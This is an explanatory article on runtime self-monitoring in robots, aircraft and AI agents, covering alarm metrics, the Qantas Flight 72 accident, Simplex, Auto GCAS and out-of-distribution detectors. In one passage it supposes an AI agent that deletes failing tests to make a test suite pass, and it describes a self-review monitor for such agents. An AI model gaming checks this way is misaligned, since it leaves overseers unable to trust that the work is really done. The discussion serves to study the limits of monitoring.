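# Self-monitoring in robots and AI systems: what internal monitors can and cannot reliably detect

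## What is self-monitoring, and what is it supposed to catch?

Self-monitoring is the checking a machine does on itself while it runs. A component called the monitor follows what the rest of the machine is doing and raises an alarm when something seems wrong or when conditions leave the range the machine was designed for. Factory robots, aircraft, automated cars and software agents built on language models can all have monitors. Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, a field in which a joint committee on terminology formed in 1980. Machine learning has since made the problem harder. Engineers don't write the rules a trained neural network uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so they can't list in advance the images it will get wrong. Tests can't cover every street in every weather either, so some of the checking has to happen while the car is driving.

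### System, monitor, alarm and fallback

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a mobile robot platform that must not collide with a person. The platform is the system. The monitor uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares it with the distance the platform needs to stop. That stopping distance is v²/2a for speed v and braking deceleration a, so a platform that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre. The monitor raises the alarm when an obstacle comes that close, though engineers would add a margin. The fallback is whatever the system does next, which here is to stop. Other fallbacks include calling a person or, as in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*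 (2024), switching to a less efficient component that engineers trust more.

The same four parts appear in software. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling tools. The agent receives a list of known ways that agents of its type fail. At set checkpoints, for instance after a tool call and always before it submits its work, it checks its recent steps against the list. A match is the alarm, and the fallback is a repair loop of at most three attempts. If problems remain after that, the agent must report them and may not claim success.

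Both the laser rule and the agent's reviewer count as self-monitoring, because neither relies on an outside judge who knows the right answer. The laser rule is separate from what it monitors and would work just as well with another robot, but the agent's reviewer is the same system that did the work.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a perfect monitor exactly. Let f be the model, x an input, f(x) the model's answer and Ω(x) the right one. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which f(x) = Ω(x). The perfect monitor returns 0 on every input in that set and 1, an alarm, on every other. Different networks make different mistakes, so a perfect monitor is specific to one model. If the question has only two possible answers, reversing the model's answer at every alarm would make every answer right. Perfect monitoring of such a model is therefore as hard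 as doing the task perfectly. Real monitors instead rely on indirect signs that an answer may be wrong.

### Where a monitor attaches

The clues can come from three places: the model's inputs, its internal signals and its outputs. Two surveys, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) and *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), sort monitoring methods this way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), machine learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, also identifies the model's input, its output and its internal "situation representation" as targets for monitoring.

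An input monitor checks whether the incoming data look normal. It may check their range and frequency, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes, or look for water drops in a camera image. It can reject a bad picture before the network processes it, and engineers can develop it without changing the network. Because it is developed separately, it has no information about where that particular network is weak. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that input checks work well when the designers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the model makes practically no errors within them, but the second condition is hard to meet.

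A monitor can use the network's internal representation of an image. One method records which neurons become active on the training data and raises an alarm when a new input produces a pattern it hasn't recorded. Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult because a deep network has many layers and the most suitable one varies by dataset. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which to pick.

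An output monitor checks the results that the rest of the machine will act on. It may require the model's stated confidence to be above a minimum, or check whether the outputs are physically plausible. For example, if a detector reports a car in one video frame, loses it in the next and reports it again in the third, the detector has probably made an error. An AI agent's outputs include its actions, so reviewing its recent commands is also output monitoring. But an output carries less detail than the signals that produced it, and a monitor often needs extra context, such as earlier frames or a second sensor, to tell a bad output from a good one.

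### Four things a monitor may have to catch

A monitor that is good at detecting one of these problems may be useless for another, even though everyday speech calls them all "something going wrong". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This can happen because the system does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Most monitoring research deals with departures from the specification, which come in three forms.

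The simplest problem is a broken part, such as a faulty radar on an automated car that no longer detects objects reliably. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a search tool that returns an empty page because its server is down. If the agent takes the empty page to mean that nothing exists on the subject, it will base the rest of its work on that error. Broken parts are the easiest problem for a monitor to detect because engineers can often describe the symptoms beforehand, such as dead pixels, missing readings or noise.

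A system can also leave its operating domain, the conditions for which its designers built and approved it, while every part still works. This happens when a highway driving feature that needs visible lane lines reaches a long stretch where the lines have worn away, or when a customer asks a language model that a bank approved for questions about accounts about the dose of a medicine. An input can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, even inside the operating domain, because the data somebody collected may not cover all the conditions the designers approved. Ferreira and colleagues mention an image model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes whose labels include no dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the car may well be inside its operating domain, but the model has no correct label to give.

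Wrong outputs on ordinary-looking inputs are even harder to catch. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the best image classifier on the standard ImageNet test labelled close to 91% of pictures correctly. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the classifier got roughly one in eleven ordinary pictures wrong. In robotics, Valentin and colleagues studied an aircraft landing system in which a network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image taken several kilometres away. They explain that an image can lie well inside the operating domain, and several models can agree about it, even though the network has failed to pick out the runway features that matter. An error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position out by hundreds of metres. A monitor that checks only for unusual inputs will miss errors like these, and will also raise alarms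 on unusual inputs that the model handles well. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to score monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch, not how many unusual inputs, which seems right.

The remaining kind is behaviour that follows the specification when the specification is wrong. Suppose a car's designers specify that it must brake to a halt at every alarm, and it does so on a fast highway, where stopping is dangerous. Or suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make all of a program's tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. A monitor that compares behaviour with the stated goal will find nothing wrong in either case. Detecting the problem would require a better statement of what people wanted, and designers who had one would presumably have put it into the goal. A side condition such as "do not edit the test files" can help, because it can be easy to check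 even when the full intention is hard to write down, but someone has to think of it first.

### Operating domain and minimal risk condition

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice usually called J3016, provides the standard terms for road vehicles. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises and does the monitoring. From Level 3 up, the automated driving system performs the whole driving task and monitors its own performance. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over when it cannot continue, while Level 4 and 5 systems must handle those situations without a person.

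In J3016, the operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These can include geography, weather, time of day and the type of road. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only within a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Some of these limits are easy to check with a clock and a map, but others are harder. In another example, a highway feature handles a short gap in the lane lines by using a digital map or following the car in front, and asks the person to take over only when the lines stay obscured for longer. SAE International leaves it to the driving system to determine when such a change calls for the fallback. In practice, then, how well the boundary of the domain holds depends on how well the system can detect that it has crossed it.

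A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a person or the driving system brings a vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue, to reduce the risk of a crash. The vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive back to a depot. The definition lets the outcome vary with the type and extent of the failure, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a sharp criticism of that latitude. Three cars might stop in a live traffic lane, one because its driveshaft broke, one because a blizzard closed the road ahead, and one because it lost its sensors in a collision with a deer and can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. In the first two cases, no driving system could have done better than stop in the lane. In the third, a working driving system could still have brought the car to the shoulder, so the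 driving system itself has failed.

The criticism proposes separate terms for these cases. The attainable condition is the one this system can reach in its present state, and the expected condition is the one a sound system would reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If a minimal risk condition is whatever the car manages, every car that can stop achieves it, and the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. This matters for monitoring because a damaged system would then meet the standard even if it did much worse than a sound one. J3016 does cover the extreme case, in which the driving system is too badly damaged to bring the car to a controlled stop. The vehicle then does so through a separate "failure mitigation strategy", which is not a function of the driving system.

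### How good is a monitor?

A monitor's miss rate is the share of failures that raise no alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct operation during which the alarm goes off. Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so either rate alone is a poor measure of how well a monitor works.

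Researchers therefore often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Valentin and colleagues report 0.96 on an artificial dataset for a monitor that reads their landing network's internal features. That figure alone does not determine how many false alarms a crew would get.

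A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on four in five of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Ferreira and colleagues note that the raw confidence scores of neural networks tend to be too high. Even a calibrated model's confidence may not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right nine times in ten and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

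Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the harm, and it has to be longer than the fallback takes. Under J3016, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the driver to take over. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. A slow monitor shortens the warning time, which is a drawback of methods that run a large network many times on each image.

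A monitor can score very well on all these measures even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and one in every 1,000 is a failure. Its monitor catches 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 2%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct operation | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

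Of 2,088 alarms, 90 are real, or about 4%. The monitor is working properly, but correct decisions outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so false alarms on 2% of the correct decisions far outnumber real alarms on 90% of the failures. If the same monitor were used on a system that failed once in every ten decisions, 83% of its alarms would be real. For about half the alarms to be real in the original system, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%.

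The example also shows that some common measures can be misleading when failures are rare. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that the monitor classifies correctly, is 98.0% here, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, since this monitor scores 0.94 when treated as a yes-or-no signal with ties counting half. Another common measure is the share of failures caught at a 5% false alarm rate, but in this system that rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is more useful, provided it is measured with failures as rare as they are in actual use.

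The monitor is still useful. When it raises no alarm, the chance of a failure drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, assuming that the 90% detection rate holds up in use and the monitor does not fail on the same cases as the system. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback, meaning what happens after an alarm. If a person spends ten seconds checking each one, all 2,088 alarms take just under six hours, a modest amount of time for catching 90 failures. But if every alarm stops a car on a highway, the monitor causes 1,998 needless stops in fast traffic.

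## What can fixed rules and comparisons between sensors detect?

The simplest monitors use no machine learning. An engineer writes down a condition that holds as long as the machine is working properly, such as a battery voltage between 22 and 29 volts, and the monitor tests it many times a second. These checks are fast and need little computing power, and anyone can read them to see what they cover. They work best for detecting broken parts, which tend to have predictable symptoms.

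### Built-in tests, range checks and voting

In a built-in test, a component checks its own hardware, for example by writing a known pattern into memory and reading it back. A timeout detects a component that has stopped sending data. If a laser scanner should deliver a scan every 100 milliseconds and nothing has arrived for 300, the monitor raises an alarm. A scanner that has frozen and keeps sending its last scan on schedule will pass, because a timeout checks only when data arrive.

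A range check rejects a reading outside fixed limits, such as an outdoor temperature of 400 degrees. A plausibility check compares a reading with earlier readings or with the laws of physics. For example, it can flag a car's speed reading that drops from 30 to 10 metres per second in a tenth of a second, because a car cannot slow that quickly unless it crashes. Neither check detects a wrong reading that stays within the limits and changes slowly.

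To catch that kind of error, a monitor needs a second measurement of the same thing. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor can't tell which. With three, it can take a vote, usually by using the median. If three altimeters read 1,000, 1,010 and 4,000 metres, the median is 1,010, while the average is 2,003. A single faulty sensor cannot push the median outside the range of the two good readings, however wrong it is. But if two sensors are faulty and agree with each other, the vote rejects the good one.

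The Airbus A330 airliner combines all these checks. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on an accident to an A330, describes how they worked at the time. Each of the five flight control computers had built-in tests and two separate channels. One channel computed the commands, and the other repeated the computation and compared the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, though from the same specification. A difference counted as a fault only if it stayed above a threshold for a set time. This delay helped reduce false alarms, because the channels sampled the sensors at slightly different moments and could briefly disagree without any fault.

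The main flight control computers also checked the data from three units that supplied airspeed, angle of attack and other data. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Twenty-five times a second, the computers compared each unit's angle of attack with the median of the three. If one unit's value differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

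### How false readings got through on Qantas Flight 72

The computers used the median for most quantities, but not for angle of attack. One angle-of-attack sensor sits on the left of the fuselage and the other two sit close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be off by a similar amount, and the median then comes from one of them even if the left sensor is the most accurate. Airbus therefore had the computers average the left sensor and one of the right-hand sensors.

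A single bad reading moves an average much more than a median, so Airbus added two safeguards. The computers limited how fast the average could change. If either of the two averaged sensors differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 when one of its three data units began to send intermittent false readings marked as valid. The ATSB used simulations to reconstruct how these led to the first sudden dive:

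1. The faulty unit sent a false angle of 50.6 degrees. This was far from the median, so the computers held the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The false reading lasted less than a second, so the one-second rule did not exclude the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took the current average for one sample, without limiting its rate of change or comparing it with the third sensor. A second false reading was present at that moment, so the average was (50.6 + 2.3)/2, or about 26 degrees.
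4. Normal processing resumed. The limit on the rate of change, meant to keep sudden errors out, now slowed the return to the correct value.

An angle of 26 degrees would mean that the aircraft was about to stall. Two protective functions together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. When the aircraft dived, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

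The computers also had a range check. One of the two protective functions, which supplied 4 of the 10 degrees, would have switched off if the processed angle had left the range from −10 to +30 degrees. The raw reading of 50.6 was outside that range, but averaging reduced it to 26, so the function stayed on. The comparison between channels reported a fault because the two channels had sampled the false readings at different moments, but by then the dive had begun. A second computer running the same algorithm took over control of the elevators, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes after the first dive.

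This was a good monitor by most standards. It could handle a single false reading, a sudden lasting jump or a steady drift in one sensor, and the ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which the monitor's weakness had affected an aircraft's flight path. The designers had considered two sensors going wrong together, which they judged extremely improbable, but not two brief errors from one unit, 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations all missed that case, and none of the data unit's built-in tests targeted this kind of fault. The flaw was in the algorithm's sequence of steps, so adjusting a threshold would have been the wrong repair. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

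### Checking a formal rule while the machine runs

A sensor check tests whether a reading is believable. Engineers can also write rules for what the whole machine must do, and a program can test those rules while the machine runs. For example, a mobile robot might have to stay more than 2 metres from any obstacle. In signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time, this rule is "always d > 2", where d is the distance in metres. At each time step the monitor computes a margin, d − 2. When the margin is positive, the robot is following the rule with that much distance to spare. The margin for the run so far is the lowest margin at any time step.

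| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Lowest margin so far (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The robot breaks the rule by 10 centimetres at 2.0 seconds. The last column then stays at −0.1 because backing away does not undo the violation. An alarm at 2.0 seconds comes too late to prevent the violation, but a monitor that extrapolates from earlier margins could raise one at 1.5 seconds. The margin fell by 0.5 metres between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, and another fall of that size would take it to −0.2.

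Rules can also include deadlines. For example, a rule might require the robot to slow to below 0.5 metres per second within one second whenever an obstacle is closer than 3 metres. The distance first drops below 3 metres at 1.0 second, so the monitor can't reach a verdict until 2.0 seconds unless the robot slows down sooner. By then, the robot has already broken the first rule. To calculate the margin of such a compound rule, the monitor takes the lowest margin over the period for "always" and the highest for "at some point within". Since this rule mixes metres with metres per second, only the sign of the result means much unless the engineers put the two on a common scale.

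These calculations use the measured distance. If the scanner can be off by 0.4 metres either way, the margin of 0.3 metres at 1.5 seconds does not prove that the robot kept the rule, because the true distance may have been 1.9 metres. The monitor can correct for a known maximum error by requiring a margin above 0.4 metres, but this does not help with a glass door that the laser passes straight through.

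### Simplex and run-time assurance

An alarm is most useful if something dependable can take over. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published Simplex, a design for using a controller that nobody has been able to verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

Sorting a list is a small example. A fast program that nobody has proved correct sorts the list first. A checker then tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result fails the test or arrives late, a slower program with a proof of correctness sorts the original list instead. The user gets a sorted list every time, even if the fast program has many errors.

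A robot cannot take back a collision, so its checker has to act before the complex controller makes an irreversible mistake. The checker needs to know the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the rule. It hands over control when the robot might leave that region before the next check. For the robot in the table, the simple controller just brakes. If the top speed is v, the time between checks is T and the braking deceleration is a, the checker must switch at a distance of

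2 + vT + v²/2a metres.

The second term is how far the robot can travel before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance. With a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, a check every half second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the threshold is 2 + 0.6 + 0.36, or 2.96 metres. The reading at 0.5 seconds is 3.4 metres, which is above this, so it passes. At 1.0 second the reading is 2.8 metres, so the checker switches, and the robot stops 2.44 metres from the obstacle without breaking the rule. If the scanner may be off by 0.4 metres, the threshold rises to 3.36 metres. Each allowance like this makes the robot safer but makes it brake more often when the complex controller was about to turn away anyway.

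Sha's case for Simplex rested on the effort needed to make software reliable. According to Foo's summary in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, splitting a budget among several different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, and the most important thing is a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives an exponential reliability function, in which a program with failure rate λ runs without failure for a time t with probability e^(−λt). For an example, we can set λ equal to the program's complexity divided by the effort that goes into it.

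With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, a single program runs for one unit of time without failing with probability e^(−0.1), or 90%. If the team divides the same effort equally among three versions, the probability for each is e^(−0.3), or 74%. Even if the versions fail independently, a majority vote among them is right only 83% of the time, so the single program is more reliable. If the team instead spends half its effort on the complex program and half on a simple core with a complexity of 0.2, the probabilities are 82% for the complex program and 96% for the core. There is then about a 99% chance that at least one of them runs without failing, provided that their failures are independent and the checker makes no mistakes. Those two conditions are hard to meet, but the core's advantage comes mainly from being simple enough to get right.

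Aviation has a standard for this idea, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before the flight that a function is correct. It covers complex functions and off-the-shelf software that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The complex function can stay unproven, but ASTM requires the smaller components of the assurance system to meet the level of rigour that a safety assessment sets. Engineers also have to determine where the safe boundary lies, because a misplaced boundary would defeat the system even if every component worked perfectly.

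### A camera-guided aircraft on the runway

Taxiing is a test case for this approach because the task is simple to state and relies on a neural network to interpret camera images. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one experimental system for an unmanned aircraft. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a network with more than two million adjustable parameters estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its direction and the centreline) from each image. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies TaxiNet, another network that performs this task, using safety rules that limit the same two errors based on the dimensions of the taxiway.

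In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that would make an experimental system built by Boeing fail. Some conditions took the aircraft far from the centreline, and others took it off the runway. Retraining the network using these results removed several of the failures. But a search like this finds only failures under the conditions it tries, so a monitor is still useful during operation.

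Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes placing the learned component inside a design that follows the earlier, 2017 version of F3269. Monitors detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. Ideally, engineers would use formal methods to prove that the design as a whole permits only safe behaviour, even if the network behaves unexpectedly. Cofer and colleagues applied run-time assurance to learning-based taxiing in a 2020 conference paper, and their 2022 paper covers a flight test of a collision-avoidance network under the same kind of protection. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites both papers. A flight test shows that engineers can build and fly such a system, but measuring how often the monitor misses unsafe behaviour takes far more flight hours.

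A monitor can miss a violation if it gets the aircraft's position from the same network that the controller uses. Suppose the rule is to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The aircraft has drifted 7 metres away, but the network's estimate is 1 metre. A monitor that uses this estimate computes a margin of 4 metres when the true margin is −2, so it raises no alarm, even though the rule is sensible and the subtraction is correct.

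The monitor therefore needs its own measurement, such as a satellite position compared with a map of the runway. This measurement can be too coarse for good steering, because the monitor only needs to detect that the aircraft is drifting toward the edge of the runway. If the measurement is accurate to within 2 metres, an alarm set to a reading of 3 metres will sound by the time the aircraft reaches the 5-metre limit.

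### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

In a fighter aircraft, the pilot is the unverified controller. Hard turns can make a pilot black out, and in cloud a pilot may feel level while flying upside down towards the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the US Air Force began using it in late 2014.

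The system uses the aircraft's position, motion and physical limits, along with a digital map of the terrain, to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override it. Like Simplex, it pairs a complicated controller with a predictive check and one standard manoeuvre.

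False alarms were a serious concern because fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose and might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The designers therefore delayed its response until late in the dive. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that they intended the system to step in when the aircraft came within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so if the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably unconscious or disoriented. Waiting this long leaves almost no warning time, which is acceptable only because the recovery is automatic. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of F-16 flight tests included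 about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, some over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

The Air Force's latest figure is from April 2022, when its Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, The Aviationist reports. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the F-22 cases as a definite save. In one disputed case, from 2016, the pilot pulled up after an audible warning, before the system had taken control. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That total leaves out the F-22s and may not be a new count, since it matches the numbers on Lockheed Martin's product page.

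Even the lowest of these counts is a strong result, since each case is an aircraft that would probably have crashed. But calculating a miss rate would also require the number of crashes that the system should have prevented and did not. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind, but that is a developer's claim about its own product.

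Auto GCAS had advantages that the A330's filter lacked. The ground stays where the map shows it, and a single manoeuvre deals with nearly every case. Most importantly, the system does not get its information from the part that fails. A pilot's sense of balance can be completely wrong while the satellite position and the terrain map remain correct. On Qantas Flight 72, the false readings went to both the flight controls and the check meant to protect them.

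Auto GCAS can still detect only the dangers its rule covers, and only when it has the data it needs. It was not built to detect other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system for mid-air collisions. Auto GCAS also depends on other cockpit equipment. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, Taiwan lost an F-16V on 6 January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and the loss led to calls to install it sooner. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that the system could not have worked with the mission computer down, because it takes its data from that computer.

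## Can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

The rules in the previous section test quantities an engineer can name, such as a distance or an angle. No such quantity measures how much a camera image differs from the training data. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, which can all be within their normal range when the image shows something entirely new. Out-of-distribution detectors therefore reduce the whole input to a single score and compare it with a threshold.

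*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses a score that measures familiarity, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% cause false alarms. The monitor's miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Researchers call this share FPR95, for "false positive rate", because they count an accepted input as a positive.

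### Scores from the network's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, uses a classifier's highest softmax probability as the familiarity score. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses, and its logits for one picture are (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. Doubling the logits to (8, 2, 0) raises the top probability to 0.997.

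The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the network's internal features. Ignoring any constant terms, a picture that activates every feature twice as strongly will double every logit. Confidence can therefore rise with the strength of the features, whether the picture shows a familiar object, such as a cat, or an unfamiliar one, such as a suitcase.

The top probability is better at showing that two categories fit an input about equally well than at showing that the input is unfamiliar. A blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog might have logits (2, 2, 0) and a top probability of 0.47. An alarm makes sense there, even though the training data include plenty of cats and dogs. But an unfamiliar object that looks a little more like a horse than anything else can get a high top probability.

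The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the overall level of the logits:

S = ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) both give a top probability of 0.94. Their energy scores are 4.07 and 1.07, and the detector treats the input with the lower score as less familiar. This works if familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. It doesn't protect against the doubling problem, since doubling (4, 1, 0) raises the energy score from 4.07 to 8.00.

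### Distance, disagreement and reconstruction

Another approach is to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Let φ(x) be the list of feature values for input x, usually from the layer just before the logits. Engineers compute the mean μ_c of these features for each category c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is then

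D(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and a larger value means a less familiar input. Lee and colleagues introduced this detector in 2018. Because of Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training data vary little. Take a single category with its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input at (2, 0) has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an input at (0, 2) has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, even though both are two units from the mean.

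A detector that uses only a network's features cannot separate two inputs that produce the same features. If a network sorts almonds by shape and discards colour along the way, a blue almond will look normal in the last layers. Earlier layers may still carry the colour, so the choice of layer matters. Krumpl and colleagues fitted a weight to each layer of several networks and found that early layers worked best for some medical images, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for everyday photographs. The best weights also changed with the set of unfamiliar images used to fit them.

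An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them to agree on the training data but leaves them freer to differ elsewhere. For M networks with predictions p₁, …, p_M and an average prediction p̄, a common measure of disagreement is

H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M))/M,

where H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If two networks both assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog, their disagreement is zero, because they are unsure in the same way. If one is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog, the average is again 50–50, but the disagreement is ln 2, or 0.69. The measure is also zero when all the networks are confident of the same wrong answer.

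Running several networks takes several times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network and runs it repeatedly, each time with a different random set of its units switched off. Ferreira and colleagues say the method is popular because it is easy to implement, but conclude that approximate methods of this kind are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

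Reconstruction uses a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress an image x into a short list of numbers and rebuild it as x̂. The suspicion score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two images. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Ferreira and colleagues describe how researchers used one in a driving simulator to try to predict a car's misbehaviour in unexpected weather. They also warn that the autoencoder may learn different features from the network it monitors, which introduces its own bias. Very plain images, such as a blank wall, are also a problem because they are easy to rebuild whether or not the training data contained any walls.

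The same idea can work on features instead of pixels. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of a new input's features that lies outside those directions, called the residual, serves as a reconstruction error. If an input deviates from the mean by (3, 4) and the detector keeps only the first direction, the squared residual is 25 − 9 = 16. Krumpl and colleagues' detector, PRISM, joins features from early, middle and late layers into one list, computes a Mahalanobis distance and a residual, and multiplies the two. It needs no examples of unfamiliar images. In their test, it added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

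### Near and far cases in recent benchmarks

To test a detector, researchers train a network on one dataset and then mix in images from others. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides the other datasets into near and far sets. According to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), near sets contain new categories that are similar in meaning to the familiar ones, while far sets differ substantially in content or style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the similar photographs in CIFAR-100 would be a near set and the handwritten digits in MNIST a far set.

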